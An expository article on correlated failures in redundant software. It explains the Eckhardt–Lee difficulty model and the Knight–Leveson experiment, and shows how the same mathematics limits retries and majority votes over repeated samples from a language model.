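# Correlated failures in N-version programming and in repeated sampling of AI models

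## Redundancy, voting and the assumption of independent failure

Redundancy in engineering means doing the same job more than once so that a single failure does not bring down the whole system. Designers triple the circuits in a spacecraft or give an aircraft several flight computers. In software, several separately written programs can compute the same result and vote on it. Similarly, users of artificial intelligence may ask a language model the same question ten times and take the most common answer. Redundancy gives its full benefit only if the copies fail independently, meaning that one copy's failure does not make another's more likely. Engineers have argued since the 1970s about how far programs meet that condition, and researchers now ask the same about AI models.

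### Wear and design faults

In triple-modular redundancy, the classic hardware scheme, three identical modules receive the same input, and a voting circuit passes on whatever at least two of them output. If a part burns out in one module, the other two still determine the result. A module can be a whole computer or something as small as an adder. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) builds on an idea of John von Neumann's and analyses the scheme for computers in space and military use.

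Redundancy works in hardware because parts mostly wear out separately. A dead transistor in one module has no bearing on the matching transistor in another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) wrote in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that hardware designers could assume that components did not share design faults and that each degraded on its own. The assumption sometimes fails even for hardware. An aircraft once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

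A program doesn't wear out at all. Its failures come from mistakes that people made in writing or changing it, and a copy of the program contains the same mistakes. If every copy receives the same input, then an input that triggers a design fault makes them all fail at once, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out. (Copies that run slightly out of step can escape some failures, because they are then not in quite the same state.)

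The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the textbook case of redundant units failing together. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and it converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer without guarding against values that were too large. Ariane 5's trajectory produced such a value. The backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, according to extracts from the official report put online by Universität Bielefeld. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

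The units shut down because the specification required a unit to stop its processor after any software exception. That rule makes sense when one unit has a random breakdown, since the other is presumably fine, but here neither unit had broken. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the outcome as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment" and traces the rule to a culture of planning only for random hardware failures.

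### N-version programming

To avoid the problem with copying a program, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1977–78. In this method, N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The specification fixes what the program must do, the format of its data, the points at which the versions' results are compared and the rule for comparing them. The teams may use different programming languages and algorithms. All N versions run in parallel on every input, and a voter selects the majority's output.

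Chen and Avižienis conjectured that "independence of programming efforts will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. The method therefore emphasizes keeping the teams apart. Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, lists isolation rules, communication protocols and explicit diversity requirements as parts of the development process. But the separation is never complete, because all the teams work from the same specification, and if one team finds a mistake in it, the project's managers send the correction to every team.

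Some early systems used only two versions. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and a large enough difference between their outputs disconnected the system after a short delay. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their outputs differed. With two versions there is no majority when they differ, so a mismatch can only trigger a stop or a backup, which suits a railway signal better than a system that has to keep working.

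Advocates of N-version programming hoped it would do more than catch failures during operation, and Knight and Leveson collected their arguments in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Testing would take less work, because testers could check whether the versions agreed instead of working out the correct answers by hand. Each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. All these arguments depend on shared failures being very rare, and Knight and Leveson's experiment found them to be much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

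The hope behind redundancy is older than electronic computers. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Charles Babbage was probably the first to advocate using two computers, at a time when a "computer" was a person who did sums. But he warned in a letter about his calculating engine that "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors". People could also make the same error without a faulty table. Two computers separately worked out the position of the star χ Cephei for a catalogue of the Astronomical Society and got the same wrong figure. The catalogue's examiner missed the error. Francis Baily suspected a mistake and recalculated the position, but at first he got the same wrong figure.

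### Faults, failures and independence

A *fault* is a defect in a program's text, such as a missing check or a wrong formula. A *failure* is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference for these terms, defines an *error* as the incorrect internal state that a fault produces, which may or may not reach the output. A fault can lie dormant for years, as the unguarded conversion on Ariane did until the software was used on a rocket with a different trajectory.

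A program that fails on an input will normally fail on that input every time until someone repairs it. We can still speak of its chance of failing because nobody knows which input will arrive next. A program with a 0.01 chance of failing is one that fails on 1% of the inputs it receives in use.

A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. Matching outputs are worse, because two versions with the same wrong answer outvote a third that is right, and the system doesn't detect the error. If all three versions give different answers, there is no majority, so the system can at least raise an alarm. Eckhardt and Lee cautiously count both cases as failures, because a critical system may have no safe fallback.

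Two versions have *statistically independent* failures if knowing that one failed on an input does not change the chance that the other did. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely inputs and each version fails on 100 of them. If the failures are independent, the versions should share about one failing input. If they share 20, their failures are not independent, even if the teams worked in complete isolation, because isolated teams can still stumble over the same hard part of a problem. The everyday and statistical meanings of "independent" are easy to confuse, and Littlewood and colleagues put the word in quotation marks when they first apply it to teams.

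### The arithmetic that independence allows

Suppose three versions each fail independently with chance p. A two-out-of-three vote fails if exactly two versions fail, which has chance 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has chance p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³. This counts every coincident failure of two or more versions as a system failure, as Eckhardt and Lee do. With p = 0.01, the vote fails with chance 0.000298, about 34 times less often than a single version. With p = 0.001, it fails about three times in a million, more than 300 times less often than a single version.

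For any odd number N of versions, the chance that a majority fails is the sum of C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ over every i from (N + 1)/2 up to N, where i is the number of versions that fail and C(N, i) counts the ways to pick which ones. For small p, this chance is roughly proportional to p² with three versions, p³ with five, and p to the power (N + 1)/2 in general. Knight and Leveson describe a larger expected gain, with the chance of failure falling as the N-th power of p, which is correct for a system that fails only when every version fails.

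With retries, one correct attempt can be enough. A recovery block runs one version of a program, checks the output, and moves on to another version if the check rejects it. If the checker is perfect, the procedure fails only when all k attempts fail. If the attempts fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of that is p^k.

| Chance that one attempt fails | Two-out-of-three vote fails | Three-out-of-five vote fails | Three tries with a perfect checker all fail |
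|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

Voting does harm when a single attempt is wrong more than half the time, and adding voters then makes the result worse. Retrying with a perfect checker has no such threshold, because one correct answer is enough. Even if each attempt fails nine times in ten, 20 independent attempts will include at least one success about 88% of the time, but many tasks have no perfect checker to identify it.

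Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded from the voting formula that redundancy should be applied to parts that are already reliable. Under the failure law they assume, a computer has a 0.37 chance of running for its average time to failure without failing. Tripling the whole machine and voting once lowers that chance to about 0.31. Splitting the machine into 60 modules, tripling each and voting at every step raises it to 0.95, because each module is far more reliable than the whole machine. The voting circuits can fail too. If each one works with probability 0.999, the machine's reliability cannot exceed 0.988, however finely the designer divides it.

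Redundancy also seems to reduce the testing needed to show that a system of programs is reliable. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. Each tenfold tightening of the target takes ten times as many tests, so one in a million would take around 4.6 million. Suppose instead that a system stays safe as long as either of two programs works, and that each program fails once in 1,000 demands. The two rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, in which case both programs fail together once in a million demands. Roughly 4,600 tests of each program would then seem to be enough.

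### Samples from a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore produce a different answer each time, and each answer is called a *sample*. Users can reduce the randomness, but the answers then become nearly identical, so repeating the question adds little.

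People use this variation the way engineers used separate programs. In a retry, they draw up to k samples and keep one that a checker accepts, such as a program that passes its tests. In a vote, they draw several samples and return the most common answer, even if it falls short of a majority. In a cross-check, they have a second sample or a different model answer the same question or review the first answer, and treat disagreement as a warning.

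Repeated samples fall between identical units, like the two on Ariane, and programs written by separate teams. They come from the same trained network, but the random draws can lead them to different answers. Switching to a different model also changes the network, though its developers may have trained it on much of the same text.

The formulas hold for all of these if failures are independent, but even a small overlap in failures can noticeably reduce the promised gain. Suppose that three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and that a tenth of each version's failures occur on inputs where all three fail. The vote then fails on at least 0.1% of inputs, more than three times the 0.03% expected under independence. Three tries with a perfect checker also fail on at least 0.1% of inputs, which is a thousand times the one in a million that the formula gives. If every further attempt fails on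 those same inputs, more retries cannot bring the failure rate below 0.1%.

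## Why separately made versions fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and in 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA's Langley Research Center based a mathematical model on this. In their model, unless every input is equally hard, even versions written by perfectly isolated teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

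### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee model writing a program as a random draw from the population of all programs that people might write to the same specification. They model running the program as a random draw of an input from a *usage distribution*, which gives the chance that each input occurs in use.

The difficulty function θ(x), which links the two draws, is the share of the program population that fails on input x. It is also the chance that a program nobody has written yet will fail on x. An input can be hard because the problem itself is hard, but *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) also mentions ambiguous specifications, inexperienced staff and poor tools. So θ depends on how people develop the software as well as on the input.

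Littlewood and colleagues give a toy case with five possible inputs and four possible programs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| Program 1 (chance 0.1) | right | fails | right | fails | right |
| Program 2 (chance 0.2) | right | right | fails | fails | right |
| Program 3 (chance 0.4) | right | right | fails | fails | right |
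| Program 4 (chance 0.3) | right | right | right | right | fails |
| θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Input 4 has a difficulty of 0.7 because programs 1, 2 and 3 all fail on it, and a team has a 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 chance of writing one of them.

In the model, two teams work independently if their programs are separate draws, so that one team's choices carry no information about the other's. Salako's test for such isolation is that an observer inside one team could not tell whether another team existed. Real teams may fall short of this because, for example, a shared education can lead them to similar choices. The model's assumption of independence therefore favors N-version programming.

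On any one input, the two versions then do fail independently. If θ(x) is 0.7, both fail with chance 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second equality follows from the definition of variance. E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so (E[θ])² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is the amount by which the actual joint failure rate exceeds this. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that occurs in use.

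Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Both coins have a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would land tails with a chance of 0.25. The actual chance is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the chance of tails across the two conditions.

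The gap can be far larger when most inputs are easy. In the toy case above, a single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often. Running a second version and needing just one of them to be right removes only about a third of the failures.

Another way to see the result is to ask what one version's failure reveals about the input. If a version has just failed, the input is probably one of the hard ones, which makes the other version more likely to fail too. The chance that the second version fails, given that the first did, is

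E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

In the toy case this is 0.64, although a version's overall failure rate is only 0.0058.

Versions can therefore fail rarely without failing independently. If θ, the chance that a version fails on a given input, were 0.3 on every input, two versions would fail independently, even though they would fail together 9% of the time. If θ is zero on nearly all inputs and small on a few, joint failures are rare but still more frequent than they would be if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee thought this pattern much more realistic. They also objected to earlier attempts to describe the dependence with one correlation coefficient, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input.

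The formula gives an average over all the pairs of versions that two teams might write, and a particular pair can do better. If the faults in two versions affect entirely different inputs, the versions never fail together. Such a pair could arise by chance even from a population with constant θ.

### More versions

With N versions and a majority vote, the calculation is the same. Take the binomial formula for the failure of a majority, put in θ(x) for the failure chance p, and average the result over inputs:

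P(majority fails) = E[ Σ C(N, i) θⁱ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ], with i running from (N + 1)/2 to N.

The independence formula averages θ before applying the binomial formula instead of after, so it treats every input as if it had average difficulty.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they invented values they considered reasonable. In their main example, all programs are right on about 99% of inputs. On the remaining 1%, θ ranges from 0.01 to 0.10, and the hardest inputs are the rarest, at one in 100,000. A single version fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. Voting among five versions reduces that rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula gives a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, but five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

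No input in this example causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Shared failures can thus be a serious problem even when no part of the task leads most programmers to make a mistake.

The average failure rate is also a poor guide to how many versions a system needs. Another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations has an average failure rate of 5.5 in a million, about 37 times lower than in their main example. Three versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but 21 are needed because θ reaches 0.15 on the hardest inputs.

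### The limit on voting

As the number of versions drawn from the same population grows, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right on inputs where θ(x), the share of the population that fails on input x, is below one half, and almost certain to be wrong where it is above one half. The failure rate of the vote therefore approaches the share of inputs with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, this limit is five in a million.

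The best number of versions can also be finite. In another of their examples, the failure rate falls until N = 7 and then rises, because extra versions help on some inputs and hurt on others. On inputs with a low θ, voting among a few versions removes nearly all the failures, so adding more helps little. On inputs where θ is only slightly above one half, a small vote still succeeds fairly often, but adding versions makes it succeed less often. Past N = 7, the losses exceed the gains. Even so, the vote in this example always fails less often than a single version.

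Majority voting can fail more often than a single version. Eckhardt and Lee describe a case, which they consider unlikely in practice, in which every version is right except on one group of inputs, where a randomly chosen version fails with probability θ = 0.6. If that group made up 10% of inputs, a single version would fail 6% of the time, a majority vote of three versions 6.5%, and a majority vote of very many versions nearly 10%. If versions failed independently, voting would help whenever their average failure rate was below one half, but here the average is 6% and voting increases failures.

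They prove that there is a benefit on average if inputs whose difficulty θ is any given distance above one half are no more common than inputs the same distance below it. For instance, inputs with θ around 0.8 must not outnumber those with θ around 0.2. The condition always holds if θ never exceeds one half.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how differently retries and votes behave. Suppose that an attempt fails with probability θ = 0.1 on 80% of tasks and θ = 0.9 on the other 20%. A single attempt then fails on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of tasks on average.

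Suppose 80% of tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure per attempt, and 20% are hard, with a 90% chance. The chance that all three attempts at a task fail is 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ = 14.7%. The independence formula uses the average failure rate of 26% and gives 0.26³ = 1.8%. At least two of the three attempts fail 2.8% of the time on easy tasks and 97.2% of the time on hard ones. The weighted average is 21.7%, compared with 16.8% under independence. The table extends both calculations to larger numbers of attempts.

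| Attempts | All fail | All fail, if independent | Majority fails | Majority fails, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 1.8% | 21.7% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 0.1% | 20.5% | 11.4% |
| 11 | 6.3% | under 0.0001% | 20.02% | 4.1% |

Adding more votes after five attempts brings almost no improvement. By then voting has corrected nearly all the failures on easy tasks, and more votes don't fix the 20% of tasks that are hard. Retries with a perfect checker keep helping, because each new attempt at a hard task still has a one in ten chance of success. But progress is slow, and it takes 24 attempts to reach the failure rate that three would give if failures were independent. Retries reach a fixed limit only if some tasks fail on every attempt (θ = 1).

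The slowdown occurs because hard tasks make up a larger share of the remaining tasks after each failed attempt. The chance that a task is hard is 20% before any attempt, 69% after one failure and 95% after two. As a result, after two failures, a third attempt fails 86% of the time.

### Different methods of development

The Eckhardt–Lee result applies when all the teams draw from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work in different ways. Managers might require one team to use a different programming language, for example, or a different way of testing. Each method makes some programs more likely and others less so, or even impossible. Method A therefore has its own difficulty function, θ_A, and method B has another, θ_B. For one version made by each method,

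P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. The Eckhardt–Lee model is the special case in which θ_A and θ_B are the same function, so the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative.

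In the coin example, suppose the second coin responds to the conditions in the opposite way, so that its chance of tails is 0.6 when the first coin's is 0.4, and 0.4 when the first coin's is 0.6. Each coin still lands tails half the time, but the chance that both land tails is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, lower than the 0.25 it would be if the coins were independent.

Mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. Let q_AA be the chance that two versions made by method A both fail, with q_BB and q_AB defined in the same way. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² over inputs equals q_AA + q_BB − 2q_AB. This average cannot be negative, so q_AB is never greater than the average of q_AA and q_BB. If q_AA and q_BB are equal, a mixed pair is at least as reliable as a pair made by one method, and strictly more reliable if the two difficulty functions differ on inputs that occur in use. A manager with no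 reason to prefer either method should therefore use both.

This argument fails if one method is clearly better. Salako points out that if A has the lower θ on every input, two A versions are at least as good as a mixed pair. Littlewood and colleagues describe a possible case where A and B are the two most reliable methods, but C and D make the best pair because their failures overlap less.

For systems that need only one version to be right, Littlewood and Miller found that, other things being equal, it is best to use every available method and spread the versions as evenly as possible among them. With five versions and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1.

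They found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, where diversity can even do harm. In a hypothetical case, three rare kinds of input each make up 1% of use, and every version is right on everything else. Versions made by method A always fail on kinds 1 and 2, those made by B on kinds 2 and 3, and those made by C on kinds 1 and 3. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, and so does a vote among three A versions. With one version from each method, two of the three fail on every rare kind, so the vote fails on 3% of inputs. If one correct version were enough, the mixed system would never fail. Diversity can make it rarer for all three versions to fail together but more common for at least two to fail.

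### What the theory leaves to measurement

These models explain why failures should be correlated, but not how large the effect is in any real project, which depends on θ. Estimating θ for even one input would require many programs written independently to the same specification, and a normal project has one or a few. Eckhardt and Lee made up the values behind their figures of 17 versions and N = 7, so those figures show what can happen but not how often it does.

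Negative correlation is equally hard to establish. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions and found it was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. They add that finding the negative correlation took 13 programs made by one method and 29 by another, far more than anyone would have outside an experiment.

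Even if θ were known, it would give only averages. If pairs of programs from some population fail together once in 100,000 runs on average, a particular pair may still do much better or much worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot simply multiply two programs' failure rates and have to measure the combined system. This requires the millions of tests that assuming independence seemed to avoid.

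Testing also changes θ. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) extends the model to versions that programmers debug before use. If every repair is perfect, testing can only lower θ(x) or leave it unchanged, so the versions become more reliable. But the variation in θ may shrink or grow. In principle, testing could remove the faults that are easy to find from every version and leave the ones they share. Popov and Littlewood warn in particular that back-to-back testing, where testers run the versions on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement, can improve each version while making the versions more alike.

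### Repeated samples from one AI model

The Eckhardt–Lee model treats program versions as draws from a hypothetical population of programs. For a language model, the population is an actual one, made up of all the answers it could give to a prompt, each with its own probability, and θ(x) is the language model's error rate on task x. If the prompt and settings stay fixed, each sample is a separate random draw, so the assumption of independent development, which is doubtful for human teams, is almost exactly true.

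The samples' failures are still correlated across tasks because the error rate varies between tasks. The binomial formula works for each task with that task's own error rate, θ, and gives wrong results only when someone uses the average error rate instead. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports the expected pattern in software, where programs sampled from the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

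Sampling also lets a researcher measure θ by drawing 100 answers to each task and counting the wrong ones. Doing the same with teams of programmers would be too expensive. A second language model corresponds to a second development method with its own difficulty function, so Littlewood and Miller's formula applies to pairs of different models.

Researchers who study repeated sampling have arrived at the same mathematics. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, as 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ], where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. Since 1 − p is θ, this is one minus the "all fail" figure in the worked example. For a single task that the model can solve, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each additional attempt. The average of this chance over many tasks can shrink much more slowly, with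 each doubling of the number of attempts removing the same fraction of the remaining failures. *More Bang for the Buck* and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) both trace this slow decline to tasks whose solve rates are close to zero.

The limit on voting also carries over, with one change. The threshold of one half is right if there are only two possible answers or if the winner needs more than half the votes. With many possible answers and a plurality vote, the outcome approaches the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows, as *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over many different answers, the right answer wins a large vote even though θ is 0.6, but it loses if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time.

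Adding votes can make results worse, as in Eckhardt and Lee's example with N = 7. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of calls to a language model grew. On a set of physics questions, extra calls made the vote more accurate on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones.

If a model is wrong more often than right, however, uneven difficulty can make a majority vote more accurate than it would be with independent errors. Suppose the model is always right on 40% of yes-or-no questions and always wrong on the rest. The vote is then right on 40% of questions, no matter how many samples it includes. If the model instead had an independent 40% chance of being right each time it answered any question, the vote's accuracy would fall towards zero as samples were added. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves a related result about causes of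 error that all the voters share. Such a cause sets a minimum failure rate only if it can make each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

The average and variance of θ are not enough to predict the limiting accuracy of a majority vote. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives exact bounds on the accuracy of a majority vote over unlimited calls from the chance that one call is right and the chance that two calls on the same task are both right. In the worked example, these chances are 74% and 65%, which put the limiting accuracy between 56% and 92%. The true limit is 80%, and finding it requires knowing how many tasks have an error rate below one half.

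## The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption of independence by having 27 students write the same program separately and then running every program on a million inputs. They presented the first results in 1985 and published the full paper in January 1986.

Earlier experiments could not show whether versions fail independently. In two of them, the researchers treated any output on which both versions agreed as correct, so they would have missed a mistake that both versions shared. Other researchers had found shared faults, including 21 in one experiment, but had not designed their studies to test independence. Knight and Leveson suspected that the assumption of independence was false. They thought that people working alone on a hard problem still tend to make mistakes in the same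 places, such as boundary cases. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

### The launch interceptor task

The students wrote the decision-making part of an imaginary anti-missile system, a problem that came from an aerospace company. The program takes 2 to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

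It first checks whether each of 15 conditions is true. Most of them are geometrical. One is true if any two consecutive points lie farther apart than a given length, and another if any three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Several apply an earlier condition to points separated by a set number of other points. The lengths, radii and other limits are also inputs, so they change from one test case to the next.

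The program then combines the conditions in pairs. For each pair, an input specifies whether both conditions must be true, one is enough, or the pair doesn't matter. The results fill a 15-by-15 table, and other inputs determine which rows count. The program signals a launch only if every entry in those rows is true.

Most of the difficulty is in the geometry, and the steps that combine the conditions involve only logic. A later study, ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), checked routines that students at Syracuse University had written for the same task and found that the problems lay mainly in the calculations of angles, areas and circles.

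Computers round real numbers, so two correct programs can compute slightly different values for the same distance. This had caused false disagreements when the Research Triangle Institute used the task in an earlier experiment. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student a function that compared two numbers to six significant digits and told them to use it for all such comparisons. They also rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that the earlier experiment had exposed.

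### Writing and testing the programs

Nine of the students were at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, all in senior or graduate classes in computer science. Most had worked as programmers for less than a year, though a few had several years' experience. They wrote in Pascal and spent an average of about 48 hours reading the specification, designing the program and debugging it. The two universities used different computers and compilers.

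Knight and Leveson explained why independence mattered and told the students not to discuss the project with each other. The students could consult reference books, as programmers at two separate companies might. They emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs and could make up more. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. A common set of tests could have removed the same fault from every program that contained it, which would have made shared faults look rarer than they were.

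A faulty program could easily pass the 200 tests. If the tests resembled the later inputs, a program that failed once in 1,000 inputs had about an 82% chance of passing on its first attempt. Even the worst program in the final collection had about a 14% chance.

Between May and September 1984, 15 computers ran the programs on a million new random inputs. According to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the inputs followed a pattern of use that people at Boeing considered realistic. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and a million such events would take about 20 years if one occurred every ten minutes.

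A separate reference program, which had already been through several million tests in the earlier experiment, supplied the correct answers. Each program produced 241 results per input: the 225 entries of the table, the 15 conditions and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the 241 differed from the reference program's results or if the program raised an error, such as from taking the square root of a negative number. A program could therefore fail on an input and still make the right launch decision.

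### How often the programs failed

Six programs never failed. The other 21 failed between 2 and 9,656 times, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated. The worst program produced about half of all failures.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs. The number of faults in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed. One program had seven faults and failed 883 times, while another had a single fault and failed 554 times.

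Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. To see how many to expect if failures were independent, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The chance that no program fails on an input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ) terms, which we can call P₀. The chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ),

and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure counts, this comes to about 0.000127, or 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was ten times as high.

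Luck cannot explain the gap. If failures were independent, the number of inputs with coincident failures would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of about 127 and a standard deviation of about 11.3. The test statistic z is the distance between the observed and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations. Knight and Leveson report a z of 100.51, and anything above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. (The counts in their table give 100.2, a difference too small to matter.)

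z is this large partly because there were so many tests. With the same failure rates and only 10,000 inputs, z would be about 10, although coincident failures would still be ten times as common as expected. The next table gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Its predicted figures are calculated from the failure counts of the individual programs.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs predicted if independent |
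|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15,200 | about 18,700 |
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | under 0.00001 |

More than half of the coincident failures involved three or more programs, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. If failures were independent, nearly all coincident failures would have involved only two programs. When one program failed, the average chance that any particular other program also failed was about 1.8%, compared with 0.07% across all inputs.

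In some pairs, one version failed on every input that the other failed on. For example, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. Other versions failed mostly alone, including the least reliable version, which shared only a small part of its 9,656 failures with any program from the other university.

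Students with different teachers made the same mistakes. Versions 8 and 20 came from different universities, and in the first analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. Experience did not prevent shared mistakes. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

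### What voting achieved

The 27 programs can form 2,925 different sets of three. If exactly two programs fail on an input, a set loses the vote only if it contains both, which is true of 25 sets. If eight programs fail, 588 sets lose. Adding up the losses over the 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, then dividing by the number of sets times the total number of test inputs, gives an average failure rate of about 0.000037 for a two-out-of-three vote. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report the same figure in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. Voting made failures about 19 times rarer than they were for a single program on average.

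The same calculation works for larger sets. All the figures in this table are calculated from the published counts, and the vote is counted as failing whenever a majority of the set fails on an input.

| Programs voting | Failures per million inputs | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 3 | 37 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 0.0016 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 0.000002 |

If failures had been independent, three programs would have failed about 640 times less often than one. Going from three programs to five would have cut the failure rate by a further factor of 700, but it actually cut it by a factor of four. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate of three programs about 34-fold and that of five programs about 6,000-fold.

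Voting could still help, because no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. The measured difficulty θ never exceeded 8/27, or about 0.3, well below the one half above which adding voters does harm. A majority vote among any 17 of the programs would have been correct on all million inputs. But 17 is far more versions than a real project would pay for, and a million tests are too few to show that a system fails less than about once in a million inputs.

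The gain from voting also depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. Much of the 19-fold gain came from the worst program, which mostly failed when the others didn't, so two other programs could usually outvote it. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it, the average failure rate of a single program fell by half, but the failure rate of a vote fell only from 0.000037 to 0.000032, so the gain dropped to 11-fold. As they kept removing the worst remaining program, the gain fell to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 47-fold after nine.

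Eight of the 27 programs were more reliable than the average set of three. A customer who could have identified one of them would have done better to use it alone, but the 200-test acceptance procedure could not distinguish a program that fails four times in a million tests from one that fails 100 times.

### The mistakes in the programs

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The rest were ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever value was already in that memory location. This value was often acceptable, and the fault caused only 607 failures in a million tests. Another programmer typed the wrong index in a call to a function that examined three points, so the function received the first point's vertical position instead of the second's. Knight and Leveson were surprised that a mistake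 like this caused only 1,297 failures in a program that did little but handle arrays of points.

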